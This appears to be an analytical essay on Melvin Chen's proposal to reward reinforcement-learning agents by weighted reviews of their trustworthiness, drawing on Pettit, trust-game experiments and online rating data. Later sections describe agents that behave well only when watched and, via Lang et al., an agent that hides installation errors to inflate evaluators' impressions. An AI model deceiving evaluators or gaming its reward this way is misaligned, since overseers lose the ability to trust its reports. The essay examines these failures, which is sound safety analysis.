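# Using reviews from trustors and third parties as a reward signal for reinforcement-learning agents

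## The proposal and how it is meant to work

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The designers choose the rule that produces the number (the reward function), and they usually base it on how well the agent does the task, measured for example by points in a game or metres walked by a robot. In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Melvin Chen (2021) proposed basing it partly on what people think of the agent.

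Chen proposes capturing two groups' esteem for the agent "after the manner of restaurant and hotel reviews". *Trustors* rely on the agent for some task. *Third parties* do not rely on it but observe and judge it, and Chen wants them to be "reliable and interested". Each reviewer's verdict would be weighted by how highly others esteem that reviewer. The weighted verdicts would add up to one number, which the agent receives as its reward and which indicates how well it is doing at that step as an object of trust. Chen calls this kind of reward function *esteem-sensitive*. He took the underlying idea from Philip Pettit, who argued in 1995 that people often prove reliable because they want others to think well of them.

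### Between reliability and trustworthiness

Most of Chen's paper is about whether it makes sense to speak of trusting a machine at all. The reward proposal takes up only a few paragraphs near the end, but the theory before it matters because it determines what the reward is supposed to produce.

He describes trust as involving a trustor, a trustee, an action and a goal that the action serves. For example, a bank trusts a scoring program to rate an applicant correctly, so that the people it lends to will repay. On the least demanding account he considers, the bank trusts the program as long as it puts the probability of a correct rating at or above some threshold, say 95%. Engineers call this reliability. Sceptics answer that people rely on many things they do not trust. People are disappointed when a computer loses a file, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, and this seems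 to be because they think the friend *ought* to have kept it.

Trustworthiness requires much more. Chen follows Pettit in tying it to traits such as loyalty, virtue and prudence. People can cultivate these traits, but Chen concedes that it is not obvious how a designer could get an AI system to do so. Other philosophers are more hopeful, though the matter is open. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp have defended an account of how an AI can be trustworthy that relies on obligations arising from the system's function. J. Adam Carter thinks they largely succeed but has questioned that reliance on function. Kelp and Simion (2025) replied to him and three other commentators in *Trustworthy AI*.

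Chen aims for a middle ground and calls the work *trust-engineering*. A trustee without any admirable traits may still be *trust-responsive*, meaning that being counted on gives it a reason to do what it is trusted to do. A pocket calculator is reliable but not trust-responsive, since it works equally well whether or not anything depends on the answer. A shop assistant of middling character is trust-responsive if he takes more care because a customer is clearly relying on him.

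Chen says that being responsive to trust "requires a conscious awareness that one is being counted on", but nothing in reinforcement learning supplies that awareness. A reward changes an agent's behaviour whether or not the agent understands where the reward came from. His reply draws on an older argument that a computer with sensors, the right inputs and the right history could have rudimentary intentional states, meaning states that are about things in the world. The credit-scoring system he describes would have states about bank statements, lenders' reports and its own reviews. Even if he is right, a state about a review falls short of an awareness that a lender is depending on you. It seems more defensible to claim that training on esteem might produce an agent that *behaves* as a trust-responsive person would. Experiments can test this weaker claim, and it would be enough for most engineering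 purposes.

### Esteem or a friendly face

Chen compares his proposal with an easier way of getting people to trust machines, which is to give them trustworthy-looking faces. Psychologists have found that people judge character from faces on poor grounds. They tend to distrust low inner eyebrows, shallow cheekbones and thin chins, and to trust faces that smile or look like members of their own group. They also see baby-like faces as harmless. A robot's designers can choose any face they like, so they could use these findings to make people trust it.

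He objects that the face does not change the machine. The designers would be exploiting a weakness in users to make them trust the robot more, without making it more trustworthy. Esteem is supposed to change the trustee itself. An agent that wants the good opinion of the people it serves has to keep that opinion, and Chen thinks it can do so reliably only if it is also motivated to be trustworthy.

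Rewarding esteem is better than giving a robot a friendly face only if that last condition holds. If an agent can keep people's good opinion without deserving it, for example by sounding confident, the reward trains it to adopt a manner that makes it seem trustworthy, just as the robot's designers gave it a chin that made it look trustworthy.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Chen describes the learning problem in the standard way, as a *Markov decision process*. It has five parts, given here for a program that handles loan applications:

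- A set of *states*, the situations the agent can find itself in. One state might be an application with proof of income but no bank statement.
- A set of *actions*: approve, refuse, ask for the bank statement.
- *Transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. If the agent asks for the statement, perhaps 80% of applicants send it and 20% give up. Only the present state and action count, and how the agent got there makes no difference.
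- The *reward function*, which gives the agent a number at each step.
- A *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each step is a month and a bad loan brings a penalty after two years. With γ at 0.99, the penalty counts for about 79% of its size when the agent decides on the loan. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about 8% and has almost no effect on the decision.

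Training consists of many small adjustments. Suppose an agent approves half of all borderline applicants, and an approval brings a reward of 0.9 and a refusal 0.6 (both figures are invented), for an average of 0.75. A common family of algorithms makes actions that score above the average slightly more probable and actions that score below it slightly less so. The agent's approval rate for borderline cases might rise from 50% to 52%, then 55%, and after enough rounds the agent approves nearly all of them. If the rewards are the same, the agent learns the same thing whether reviewers prefer approvals because they are sound or only because they are quick.

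Chen would change only the reward function. He also mentions inferring it from the behaviour of trustworthy exemplars. A game that economists use to study trust shows what the change would have to achieve. One player, the trustor, has some money and sends any share of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If the trustor sends all of 10 units and the experimenter triples them, the trustee holds 30. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) has reinforcement-learning agents learn this game with anonymous players. Because nobody can think better or worse of a particular trustee afterwards, the trustee does best in a single round by keeping all 30. Chen's proposal amounts to lifting the anonymity and adding a term for esteem to the trustee's reward. Giving back half costs the trustee 15 units, so the esteem it earns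 must be worth more than 15 to change its choice.

### The credit-scoring example

Chen's example is an AI system that scores borrowers. Its trustors include lenders and other financial institutions, and its third parties may include economists and government agencies. Chen gives no figures, so the ones below are invented, as are the three reviewers. Two lenders, L1 and L2, are trustors, and a public agency, G, is a third party. Each rates two policies from 0 to 1. The *strict* policy checks documents, works slowly and rejects doubtful cases. The *pleasing* policy gives fast, confident approvals.

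| Reviewer | Role | Strict policy | Pleasing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | lender, trustor | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| L2 | lender, trustor | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| G | public agency, third party | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The lenders probably rate the pleasing policy higher because their staff see quick answers and happy customers, while the defaults come later and go to another department. The agency sees the defaults. A plain average of the ratings puts the strict policy slightly ahead, 0.73 to 0.67, but counting only the lenders' ratings puts the pleasing policy ahead, 0.85 to 0.65. The agent will learn whichever policy the weights on the ratings favour.

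The three ratings may measure different quantities rather than the same one imperfectly, which weakens the case for averaging them. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V (2026) argues that trust in AI agents that produce software is not a single measurable property of a system, because it depends on who relies on the system, how they rely on it and which properties have to hold in that setting. His framework is conceptual and he has not yet tested it, but the point applies here too. L1 wants speed and G wants few bad loans, so averaging their ratings means deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

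Chen's list of reviewers does not name loan applicants. His wording leaves room to add them, but the omission is odd, because earlier in the same paper he includes flawed decisions by lending algorithms among the things that now leave "us" vulnerable. He also says that to count on something is to build it into one's plans in a way that leaves one exposed if it fails. A couple who have put down a deposit on a house and are waiting for a credit decision seem to fit that description at least as well as the bank does. If the strict policy wrongly turns them down, no row in the table will show it. The essay *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* traces some of the public's distrust to this sort of gap between the interests of the people a tool affects and those of its designers, and recommends bringing in a broader range of stakeholders. Letting applicants review the agent would not settle the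 matter, though, because most of them would presumably like fast, confident approvals too.

### Esteem, reviews, scores and rewards

Chen moves quickly from esteem to reward, but the steps are distinct. *Esteem* is someone's good opinion of the agent. A *review* is one report of that opinion. A *reputation score* is a number computed from many reviews. The *reward* is whatever number the agent finally receives.

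Esteem, review, reputation score and reward can all differ in a single case. Suppose a loan officer at L1 has less esteem for the scoring system than she did last week, because two borrowers it approved have stopped paying. The review form covers only today's application, which went through in seconds, so she gives it 0.9. The reputation score is the average of the last ten reviews. The other nine were all 0.8, as was the one hers replaces, so the score rises from 0.80 to 0.81. If the designers have set the reward equal to the change in the score, the system receives a reward of 0.01 even though the officer's esteem for it has dropped.

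An agent trained on this signal responds to the final number calculated from the reviews, not to esteem itself. That number can reflect esteem only as well as the review form, the averaging and the reward rule allow.

### What Chen left open, and what has happened since

The sketch omits nearly all the details needed to implement it. Chen gives no formula for combining the reviews and does not say whether the result should replace or supplement the ordinary task reward. The weights depend on how highly each reviewer is esteemed, but he does not say by whom. If the reviewers rate one another, the calculation needs initial weights. He also does not discuss when reviewers should file their reviews, although the agent receives its reward signal step by step and a loan can take years to go bad. He reports no experiment or simulation and proposes no test of whether a trained agent has become trust-responsive.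 He mentions reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in its reward function, only in a footnote, as a general problem for all AI researchers.

He was open about most of this. In another footnote, he described the practical side of the paper as less developed than the theory, mentioned a new grant, and promised a full version of the proposal in a second paper.

That paper does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, his publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, included later articles on the metaverse and the technological singularity and a 2025 book on art-making as problem-solving, but no sequel on trust-engineering. He returned to trust once, in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation* (Chen, 2023), where he argued that translation software fails to earn full trust because it does not understand the languages it handles. He argued that people can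 trust the process because of the human editors who prepare the text and correct the output, since they understand the languages and can bear responsibility. The paper does not mention the esteem reward. Its argument is closer to a fallback position he allowed in 2021, that the proper objects of trust are the companies, researchers and users around an AI system rather than the system itself.

There is also no known implementation by anyone else, though one could easily exist under another name. The most similar idea in recent writing on AI safety is about people. The online essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* argues that the human brain has its own reward function, and that one part of it, "Approval Reward", explains much of why people don't generally behave like ruthless power-seekers.

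## Why wanting esteem might make an agent reliable

Chen's proposal depends on an argument about people that Philip Pettit first made in 1995. Pettit (2004) restated it in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* and asked whether it works between strangers online. He argues that trusting someone can be sensible even if that person has no special loyalty or virtue, because being trusted gives them a reason to do what they are trusted to do.

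### Trust as a compliment

Pettit distinguishes trust from mere reliance, which is acting on a fairly confident belief about what someone will do. The washerwomen of Königsberg could rely on Kant to take his walk at the same time every afternoon, but it would be odd to say that they trusted him to. Trust also requires that the trustee know about the reliance, and that the trustor expect this knowledge to give the trustee a further reason to act as hoped.

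Suppose a shop owner leaves a new assistant in charge of the till for an afternoon. Pettit's argument, applied to this case, has five steps:

1. The assistant wants people to think well of him. He wants this for its own sake as well as for what it might bring him.
2. By leaving him with the till, the owner shows that she thinks he won't steal. She could simply have told him so, but talk is cheap. Leaving the till puts her money at risk, which is better evidence of what she believes.
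3. He therefore has her good opinion already, and he will lose it if he steals.
4. Customers who see her leave take it as a sign that he is honest, so he stands to lose their good opinion too.
5. He now has a reason not to steal that he did not have before she trusted him.

Pettit calls this "a sort of bootstraps operation", because taking the risk itself improves the owner's odds. She doesn't have to think the assistant is already honest. In Pettit's terms, the desire for esteem is a *meta-disposition*. The assistant may have no habit of honesty with tills, but his desire for esteem disposes him to become honest with this one once someone trusts him with it. The owner may not even need to be confident that this will work. Pettit credits conversations with the philosopher Victoria McGeer for the idea that hope can take the place of belief.

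The argument does not show how strong the new reason is. Pettit accepts that people trade esteem for other goods, although he thinks they are more reluctant to do so the less esteem they have. An assistant with large debts might take the money and put up with the owner's contempt. An assistant who would never have stolen anyway gets an extra reason not to steal, but behaves the same.

### When the argument fails

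The argument works only under certain conditions, and each of them can fail in the shop:

- People must be able to see how the trustee performs. If money can go missing from the till without anyone noticing, the assistant can keep both the money and the owner's good opinion.
- The trustee must care what these particular people think. A student who is leaving town tomorrow may not.
- Trustworthy people must be common enough for the compliment to be credible. If nearly every assistant in town steals, onlookers will decide that the owner is a fool.
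- The trustor must not have a more obvious motive for relying on the trustee. If the owner has been rushed to hospital and nobody else is there, leaving the assistant with the till conveys nothing about his character.
- The trustee must not be under pressure that explains the reliance. If there is a camera above the till, the owner is relying on the camera, and the assistant gets little credit for a full till.

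The message in step 2 depends on all of the last three conditions, because the owner's act flatters the assistant only if people assume that she would not have done it unless she thought he was honest.

Pettit sees that his own argument threatens this assumption. Imagine that everyone in town has read it and knows that esteem is the only motive for keeping faith. The owner leaves the assistant with the till because she knows he wants her esteem, and he knows that this is her reason. If no money is missing when she returns, she will attribute this to his wish to impress her, so he earns no esteem for being honest. He then has no esteem-based reason to be honest, so she has no reason to trust him.

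Pettit answers that people are bad at seeing this motive in others. They tend to explain what others do by their character, even when the situation would explain it just as well. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*, and Pettit quotes the psychologist E. E. Jones, who proposed it as a candidate for the most robust finding in social psychology. If Jones is right, the owner will keep thinking that the assistant is honest, and he will keep expecting her to think so. Onlookers make the same mistake about the owner, assuming that she believes in the assistant when she may only be trying to motivate him.

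On this account, esteem keeps people reliable partly because they misread one another's motives. Relying on such mistakes is uncomfortable, though it may be robust among humans. Pettit points out that a person can be loyal and also want esteem, so the owner is often at least partly right about the assistant. The problem is harder with a machine, because its designers may have published its motive.

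### How people respond to being trusted

*The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) reports a laboratory test of part of this. Of the 80 participants, recruited in Oxford and mostly students, half were trustors and half were trustees. If a trustor trusted and the trustee fulfilled that trust, each gained £3. If the trustee violated it, he gained £4.50 and the trustor lost £3, so a purely selfish trustee would always violate. Each person played four rounds, each with a different partner, which produced 160 choices by trustees.

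The experimenters wanted to know whether trustees behave better when they think their partner has confidence in them. They first asked each trustor how likely her partner was to fulfil. They then showed each trustee the average of the other three trustors' answers instead of his own partner's answer, because a trustor who knew that her partner would see her answer would have a reason to exaggerate. The trustee used this average to guess what his partner had answered. The two then chose at the same time, so the trustee did not know whether she had trusted him.

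The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if the trustor withheld her trust. In the *gratuitous* game the trustee got £3 anyway, so trusting him did him no favour. In the *kind* game he got nothing. In the *needy* game he got nothing and the trustor lost £1.50, so she had more reason to take the risk.

| Game | Payoffs if the trustor withholds (trustor, trustee) | Trustees who fulfilled | Estimated rate if the trustee thinks his partner has no confidence in him | Estimated rate if he thinks she has full confidence |
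|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | £0, £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | £0, £0 | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Needy | −£1.50, £0 | 52% | 21% | 92% |

Across all three games, about 20% of the trustees with the lowest guesses fulfilled the trust placed in them, compared with about 80% of those with the highest. Bacharach and colleagues concluded that people are trust-responsive, but only when trusting them is kind or when the trustor needs to trust them.

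The trustee's guess had a clear effect in the needy game, and it seems too early to say that it had none in the gratuitous game, despite the flat line in the table. In the first statistical model, which included many possible influences, the guess had a significant effect in all three games. It lost significance in the gratuitous game only as the researchers removed other variables. In the raw figures for that game, trustees who fulfilled had guessed 47% higher on average than those who violated, close to the 44% gap in the kind game.

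This also affects the claim about causes. The researchers measured the trustees' guesses rather than assigning them at random, so the guesses may have followed from the choices. A trustee who meant to fulfil may have assumed that his partner would expect it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would produce the same curve in every game, whereas their curves differ. But the difference between the kind and needy games only just reached significance, and the gratuitous game differs from the others only after the variables have been removed. Asking people about expectations may also make them more sensitive to expectations. Guerra and Zizzo (2004), in *Trust responsiveness and beliefs*, also ran the game without asking, and as far as they could tell, the effect remained.

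Neither experiment shows that the motive was esteem. In the Oxford study, players sat behind screens and learned nothing between rounds about the others' choices, so they had little chance to win anyone's good opinion. Bacharach and colleagues mention two reasons why a trustee might not want to let a partner down. He might feel sorry for someone who expected £3 and lost £3, or he might not want her to think him untrustworthy. Their design does not separate the two. Pettit's argument and Chen's reward both depend on the second reason, the wish to be well thought of, because an agent can learn from a review what people think of it but does not gain sympathy for them.

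The researchers also suggest that their result may help explain why paying people to behave well sometimes backfires. An employer who introduces a bonus for honesty reveals that she doubted the staff would be honest without it. Staff who are trust-responsive may then become less honest.

### Whether a reward creates a desire

Pettit's first premise is that the trustee wants esteem. Chen hopes to give an agent the equivalent of this desire by including esteem in the reward function, but rewarding an agent for something does not necessarily make it want that thing. Training adjusts the agent's policy whether or not the agent sees the reward or aims at it.

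An agent that wants esteem can be less dependable than one that doesn't. Suppose two credit-scoring agents finish training with the same excellent reviews. One has learned to predict what reviewers will like and to do that, while the other has simply learned to ask for missing bank statements. As long as reviewers like bank statements, both agents behave the same way and earn the same reward. Only the first has anything like a desire for esteem. When the designers stop training and withdraw the reviewers, that agent may stop asking for statements if it can detect that nobody is reviewing its work, while the other will keep asking for them.

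Training on reviews could make an agent reliable even if the agent does not want esteem. If reviewers reward careful work, ordinary reinforcement learning may make the agent careful, just as it teaches a robot rewarded for distance to walk. Pettit's argument would add something only if the agent also responded to people's reliance on it in new tasks. The shop assistant does not need separate training for the till, the keys and the accounts, because wanting the owner's good opinion gives him a reason to take care of all three. An experimenter could test for this in a machine by training it on reviews in some tasks, then giving it an unfamiliar task in which someone visibly depends on it and it receives no reward.

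Esteem also differs from reward because it depends on other people's attitudes. Pettit distinguishes goods of this kind, such as being loved or respected, from goods that a person can have whatever anyone feels, such as money. An actor who discovers that his agent paid the audience to applaud learns that he doesn't have the esteem he wanted, even though the applause was just as loud. Reward is like money in this respect. A rating of 0.9 changes the policy in the same way whether it comes from a satisfied loan officer or from a bug in the review form.

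### Whether the agent can tell that someone relies on it

Pettit's trustee knows that the trustor is relying on him. A reinforcement-learning agent can respond only to its input, so if the input is the same whether or not anyone depends on the result, the agent must behave the same way in both cases.

Suppose some lenders act on the agent's scores directly, while others have a loan officer check every score. Fully checking an application takes time, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The full check also earns 0.3 through better reviews if the lender relies on the score, but nothing extra if an officer checks the score, because the officer would have caught any mistake. (These figures are invented.) If *p* is the share of cases in which the lender relies on the score, an agent that cannot tell the cases apart gains 0.3*p* − 0.1 on average from a full check.

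If half of the cases involve reliance, the gain is 0.05, and the agent learns to check every application fully. If a fifth do, the gain is −0.04, and it learns to check none fully, even for lenders who depend on it completely. If the input also includes whether an officer will check the score, the agent can learn to make a full check exactly when the lender relies on it. Its behaviour then matches that of a trust-responsive person, whatever happens inside the agent.

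This would be easier to test in software than in people. An experimenter could give the agent the same thousand applications several times, changing only the information about how much the lender is relying on the result, and count the full checks each time. Because she would set that information herself, she would avoid the doubt about causes in the Oxford study. She could also vary whether anyone would review the outcome, to find out whether esteem was responsible.

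It is less clear that a lender should want such an agent. Unlike a pocket calculator, which works the same way on every sum, the trust-responsive agent is careful only when someone depends on it. If the input wrongly indicates that an officer will check the score, the agent won't check the application carefully, and an officer who assumes that it did won't either.

A lender could also enter "we rely on this score" for every application, whether or not it is true. In Pettit's argument, the owner's trust is convincing because she puts her money at risk, but a lender risks nothing by filling in a field. If every lender claims to depend on the agent, the claim no longer predicts which reviews will improve with a full check, and the agent will learn to ignore it. A record that the lender had stopped checking scores by hand would be more informative.

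### A motive that everyone knows about

Even if an agent did want esteem, people who knew how it had learned to want it might not give it any. A lender who reads that the designers trained the system to raise its ratings can explain its good conduct entirely by that training, without crediting its character, just as a shop owner can explain a cashier's honesty by the camera above the till.

Pettit replied that people overlook such explanations and credit the person anyway. His evidence concerns how people explain other people, so it doesn't show whether a bank would make the same mistake about a scoring program. A bank that did would be crediting the program with traits it lacks. Chen objected to friendly robot faces because they exploit a similar weakness.

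If the bank did not make the mistake, it could still give the program high ratings for being quick and accurate. Chen's calculation needs only the ratings, so the training would still work. But the ratings would then measure satisfaction with a service, and Pettit's argument about trust would no longer be the reason to expect good results from them.

The condition about motives is also hard to meet. A bank probably uses a scoring program because it costs less than employing more loan officers. The officers use it because their manager told them to, so an observer would not conclude from their use of it that they think highly of its character.

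Bacharach and colleagues suggest that paying staff to be honest might displace honesty they already had. This objection is weaker for an agent that learns entirely from reward, because it has no earlier motive to displace.

### Strangers on a screen

In the 2004 paper, Pettit also thinks that people judge character from face (a person's face and manner), frame (the company they keep) and file (the observer's mental record of how they have behaved over time). A stranger met only online supplies none of these reliably, since one person can use many addresses and imitate someone else's. He compares the internet to the ring of Gyges in Plato's story, which makes its wearer invisible and tests whether he will stay virtuous when nobody can catch him.

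He thinks esteem does not help these strangers. If neither has reason to think the other loyal, neither can take being relied on as a sign that the other thinks well of them. For example, someone who sends money to an unknown address seems foolish or deceitful, so the recipient does not feel flattered.

An AI agent is in a somewhat better position than Pettit's stranger. Its face is worthless as evidence because designers can choose any face, but software can keep an exact log of every decision, which a lender could use to build a file. Reviews from lenders whom other lenders know would add something like a frame. The file is reliable only if the agent's identity is stable. Last year's reviews describe a different agent if the company has since updated the model and kept the name, and a badly reviewed agent can escape its file by returning under a new name.

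Pettit's pessimism is about real people with offline identities. He allows that an invented online character, such as an agony aunt on a forum, may earn trust over time from the other characters there, and this exception suits AI better than his main case does. Readers judge the agony aunt on her advice, and there is no person behind her for them to find out about. A credit-scoring agent is similar, provided it keeps one identity long enough to earn trust.

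### The machine or the people around it

Many philosophers would say that all this is irrelevant because nobody can trust a machine. Fei Song, one of the four commentators Kelp and Simion replied to, thinks that trustworthiness requires goodwill, which present AI lacks. She adds that people can feel betrayed only by something they trust. An account on which AI can be trustworthy would therefore imply that AI can betray us, which she finds hard to accept.

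Kelp and Simion deny that this is absurd. They argue that even if betrayal, unlike disappointment, requires an expectation about what someone *ought* to do, people can have that kind of expectation of a machine. A machine with a function ought to work in a certain way, as a heart ought to pump blood. They add the practical reason that AI systems now diagnose some cancers better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to use them.

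On this view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what its function requires, in the way it was designed or selected to do it. It does not need to be aware that anyone relies on it or to want esteem. This makes trustworthiness much easier for a machine to achieve than Chen supposed, and if the view is right, his middle ground of trust-responsiveness is unnecessary.

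The drawback is that a system can be trustworthy at something harmful. Carter and another commentator, Rune Nyrup, raised the case of YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching and which might do so by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. They hold that morality governs how people should use the recommender but does not affect how trustworthy it is.

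Their answer is a problem for an agent trained on reviews. Its designers may want it to identify good borrowers, but training selects whatever behavior earns good ratings. If selection determines the agent's function, then its function is to get good reviews, and an agent that wins over loan officers with fast, confident approvals counts as fully trustworthy at that function even while the bank loses money.

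Song suggests trusting the network around an AI system, as long as the people in it are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. This is close to Chen's fallback of trusting the companies, researchers and users instead of the system. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every part works. That is a good reason not to trust a whole network just because each part is trustworthy or reliable, but people can still hold particular members to account.

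Pettit's argument applies much more easily to those members than to the software. The engineers who maintain a scoring system know that lenders rely on them. They have names, colleagues and careers, and most would presumably hate to be known for a system that approves bad loans. Sending them the reviews and letting them decide what to repair would use a desire for esteem they already have. It would do less for a couple whom the system wrongly refused a mortgage, because the couple's opinion would count only if the engineers cared about it, or about the opinion of someone who had listened to the couple.

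## Collecting reviews: who rates, what they see and when

Chen's reward can teach an agent to be reliable only if reliable work brings better reviews. That connection breaks if dissatisfied users stay silent, if reviewers cannot see the agent's mistakes, or if they write their reviews before the mistakes are discovered. Online marketplaces have collected millions of ratings since the 1990s, so there is good field evidence on whether users leave reviews and how candid they are. The evidence on what reviewers see and when they judge comes mostly from theory and from experiments with chatbots.

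### Who leaves a review

After a sale on eBay in 1999, buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of text. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) analysed five months of the site's records from that year. Most of the traders were strangers to each other. In a sample of everything 1,000 sellers sold, 89% of buyer–seller pairs traded only once. Rating a stranger takes effort and mainly helps other people, yet buyers rated the seller for more than half of their purchases.

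Nearly all the ratings were positive, far more than one could reasonably expect. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that people often rate as a courtesy or in the hope of a good rating in return. Someone with a complaint has less reason to write, and may fear a lawsuit or a bad rating in reply. Even so, a seller's past feedback somewhat predicted how later sales went.

Differences in who leaves reviews can make the worse of two agents look better. In an invented example, agents A and B each serve 1,000 users. A satisfies 900 and B satisfies 700. If 60% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a review, A gets 540 good reviews and 20 bad ones, or 96% good. B gets 420 good and 60 bad, or 88% good. A still leads, but by less than the true gap of 20 percentage points. If complaining to B is so tedious that only 4% of its dissatisfied users do it, B gets 420 good reviews and 12 bad ones,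 or 97% good, and overtakes A.

People who normally stay silent seem to be less happy than those who write reviews. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average, but they did not change how many nights the listings sold or improve the quality of stays. This lack of effect matters less for training an agent, because a review on Airbnb has an effect only if later guests read it and act on it, whereas a reward reaches the agent directly.

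A bank can require its loan officers to rate a random sample of the agent's decisions, which is simpler than offering coupons and means the reviews no longer depend on who chooses to write them. It can't require this of applicants or outside economists.

### Fear of retaliation

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. By then about 70% of traders left feedback, compared with 51.7% of buyers and 60.6% of sellers in Resnick and Zeckhauser's data. If the two sides had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales (70% of 70%), but both did so in 64%. Sellers often waited for the buyer to go first. They rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them and 51% of those who had not.

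Sellers also tended to return whatever rating they got. When the seller rated second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, where 1 means complete agreement. When the buyer rated second, it was only 0.35. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had given them one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive. Buyers seem to have understood the risk of retaliation, since in most cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first.

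Of the roughly 460,000 sales in which both sides rated, 98% ended with two positive ratings. Bolton and colleagues conclude that retaliation discouraged buyers from leaving negative ratings. They considered whether eBay should hide each rating until both were in, or give buyers an extra rating that sellers could not answer. Either change could have left complaints overrepresented by weakening the habit of returning ratings, which also prompted people to report trades that had gone well. eBay chose the extra rating.

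*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes a large experiment in which Airbnb published some users' reviews at once and held back others until both guest and host had written. Holding reviews back led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings. It did not reduce *adverse selection*, the tendency of a market to attract or keep bad traders whom customers cannot tell from good ones, perhaps because the more candid ratings gave guests too little information to change whom they booked with.

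A loan-scoring agent does not rate the bank, so it has no way to retaliate unless its designers give it one. But the reviewers may be able to retaliate against one another. If lenders and the public agency rate one another to produce Chen's weights, a lender may hesitate to give a low rating to the agency that will soon rate it.

### Scores that drift upwards

In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards. Ratings can also rise partly because customers are happier.

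One explanation for inflated ratings is that raters do not want to harm the people they rate, and how much a rating harms someone depends on what others receive. If most freelancers on a site average 4.2 out of 5, a client can give a decent one a 4 without doing much damage. If most average 4.8, a 4 looks like a warning, so the same client gives a 5 for the same work. That raises the average further and puts more pressure on the next client to give a 5. When one marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate after it suddenly became public.

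Rising scores would not necessarily mislead an agent in training. If every rating goes up by half a point, the agent's reward rises without any change in its conduct, but the same actions still score above average, so training still favours them. Rising scores become a problem when they reach the top of the scale. If careful work would have earned a 4.5 and careless work a 3.5, and reluctant reviewers now give both a 5, the agent can't learn from the ratings which is better.

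Private reviews seem to suit software better than people. Pettit's shop assistant also cares what onlookers think, but a trained agent receives the same reward whether or not anyone else sees the review. Its designers could therefore collect reviews privately without weakening the reward signal.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Even a candid reviewer can only penalize mistakes she finds out about. Suppose 100 borderline applicants ask for a loan, and 85 of them would repay. An agent that approves them all makes 15 mistakes, which eventually all appear in the bank's accounts as defaults. An agent that refuses them all makes 85 mistakes, but there is no record of any of them. A reviewer who counts known mistakes will therefore prefer the agent that refuses everyone. Refusals never meet Pettit's condition that people must be able to see how the trustee performs.

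Asking the refused applicants would not solve this, because most of the 85 would say they would have repaid, and so would most of the other 15.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows what an agent learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. It studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare two attempts at a task, an algorithm infers from their choices how much reward each attempt deserves, and the agent trains on that reward. The paper's model assumes that evaluators form a belief about what they cannot see and usually choose the attempt they believe is better, more consistently when the difference seems larger.

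Every attempt then has a *true value*, which is the total reward for everything that happened, and an *apparent value*, which is an evaluator's estimate of that total from the visible part. If the visible record fits two possible sequences of events, its apparent value is the average of their true values, weighted by how probable the evaluator thinks each one is. With enough comparisons, the agent learns to maximise apparent value, provided that the same events always leave the same visible record.

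Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes evaluators overestimate its results more, on average, and its apparent value is higher.
- In *overjustification*, the agent makes evaluators underestimate its results less, on average, but its true value is lower. It has paid to make a good impression.

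They prove that at least one of these must occur if training settles on a policy that is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. A policy's average apparent value equals its average true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The learned policy has a lower true value than the best one but a higher apparent value, so it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

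In one example, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success brings the total reward to 11, and a visible failure brings it to −4. The agent can also hide the installation's error messages. A hidden failure brings the total to −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

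In the table, "even odds" means that the installation succeeds half the time, and that an evaluator who reads a log with no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. "Long odds" means that the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and that the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| Policy | Even odds: true value | Even odds: apparent value | Long odds: true value | Long odds: apparent value |
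|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

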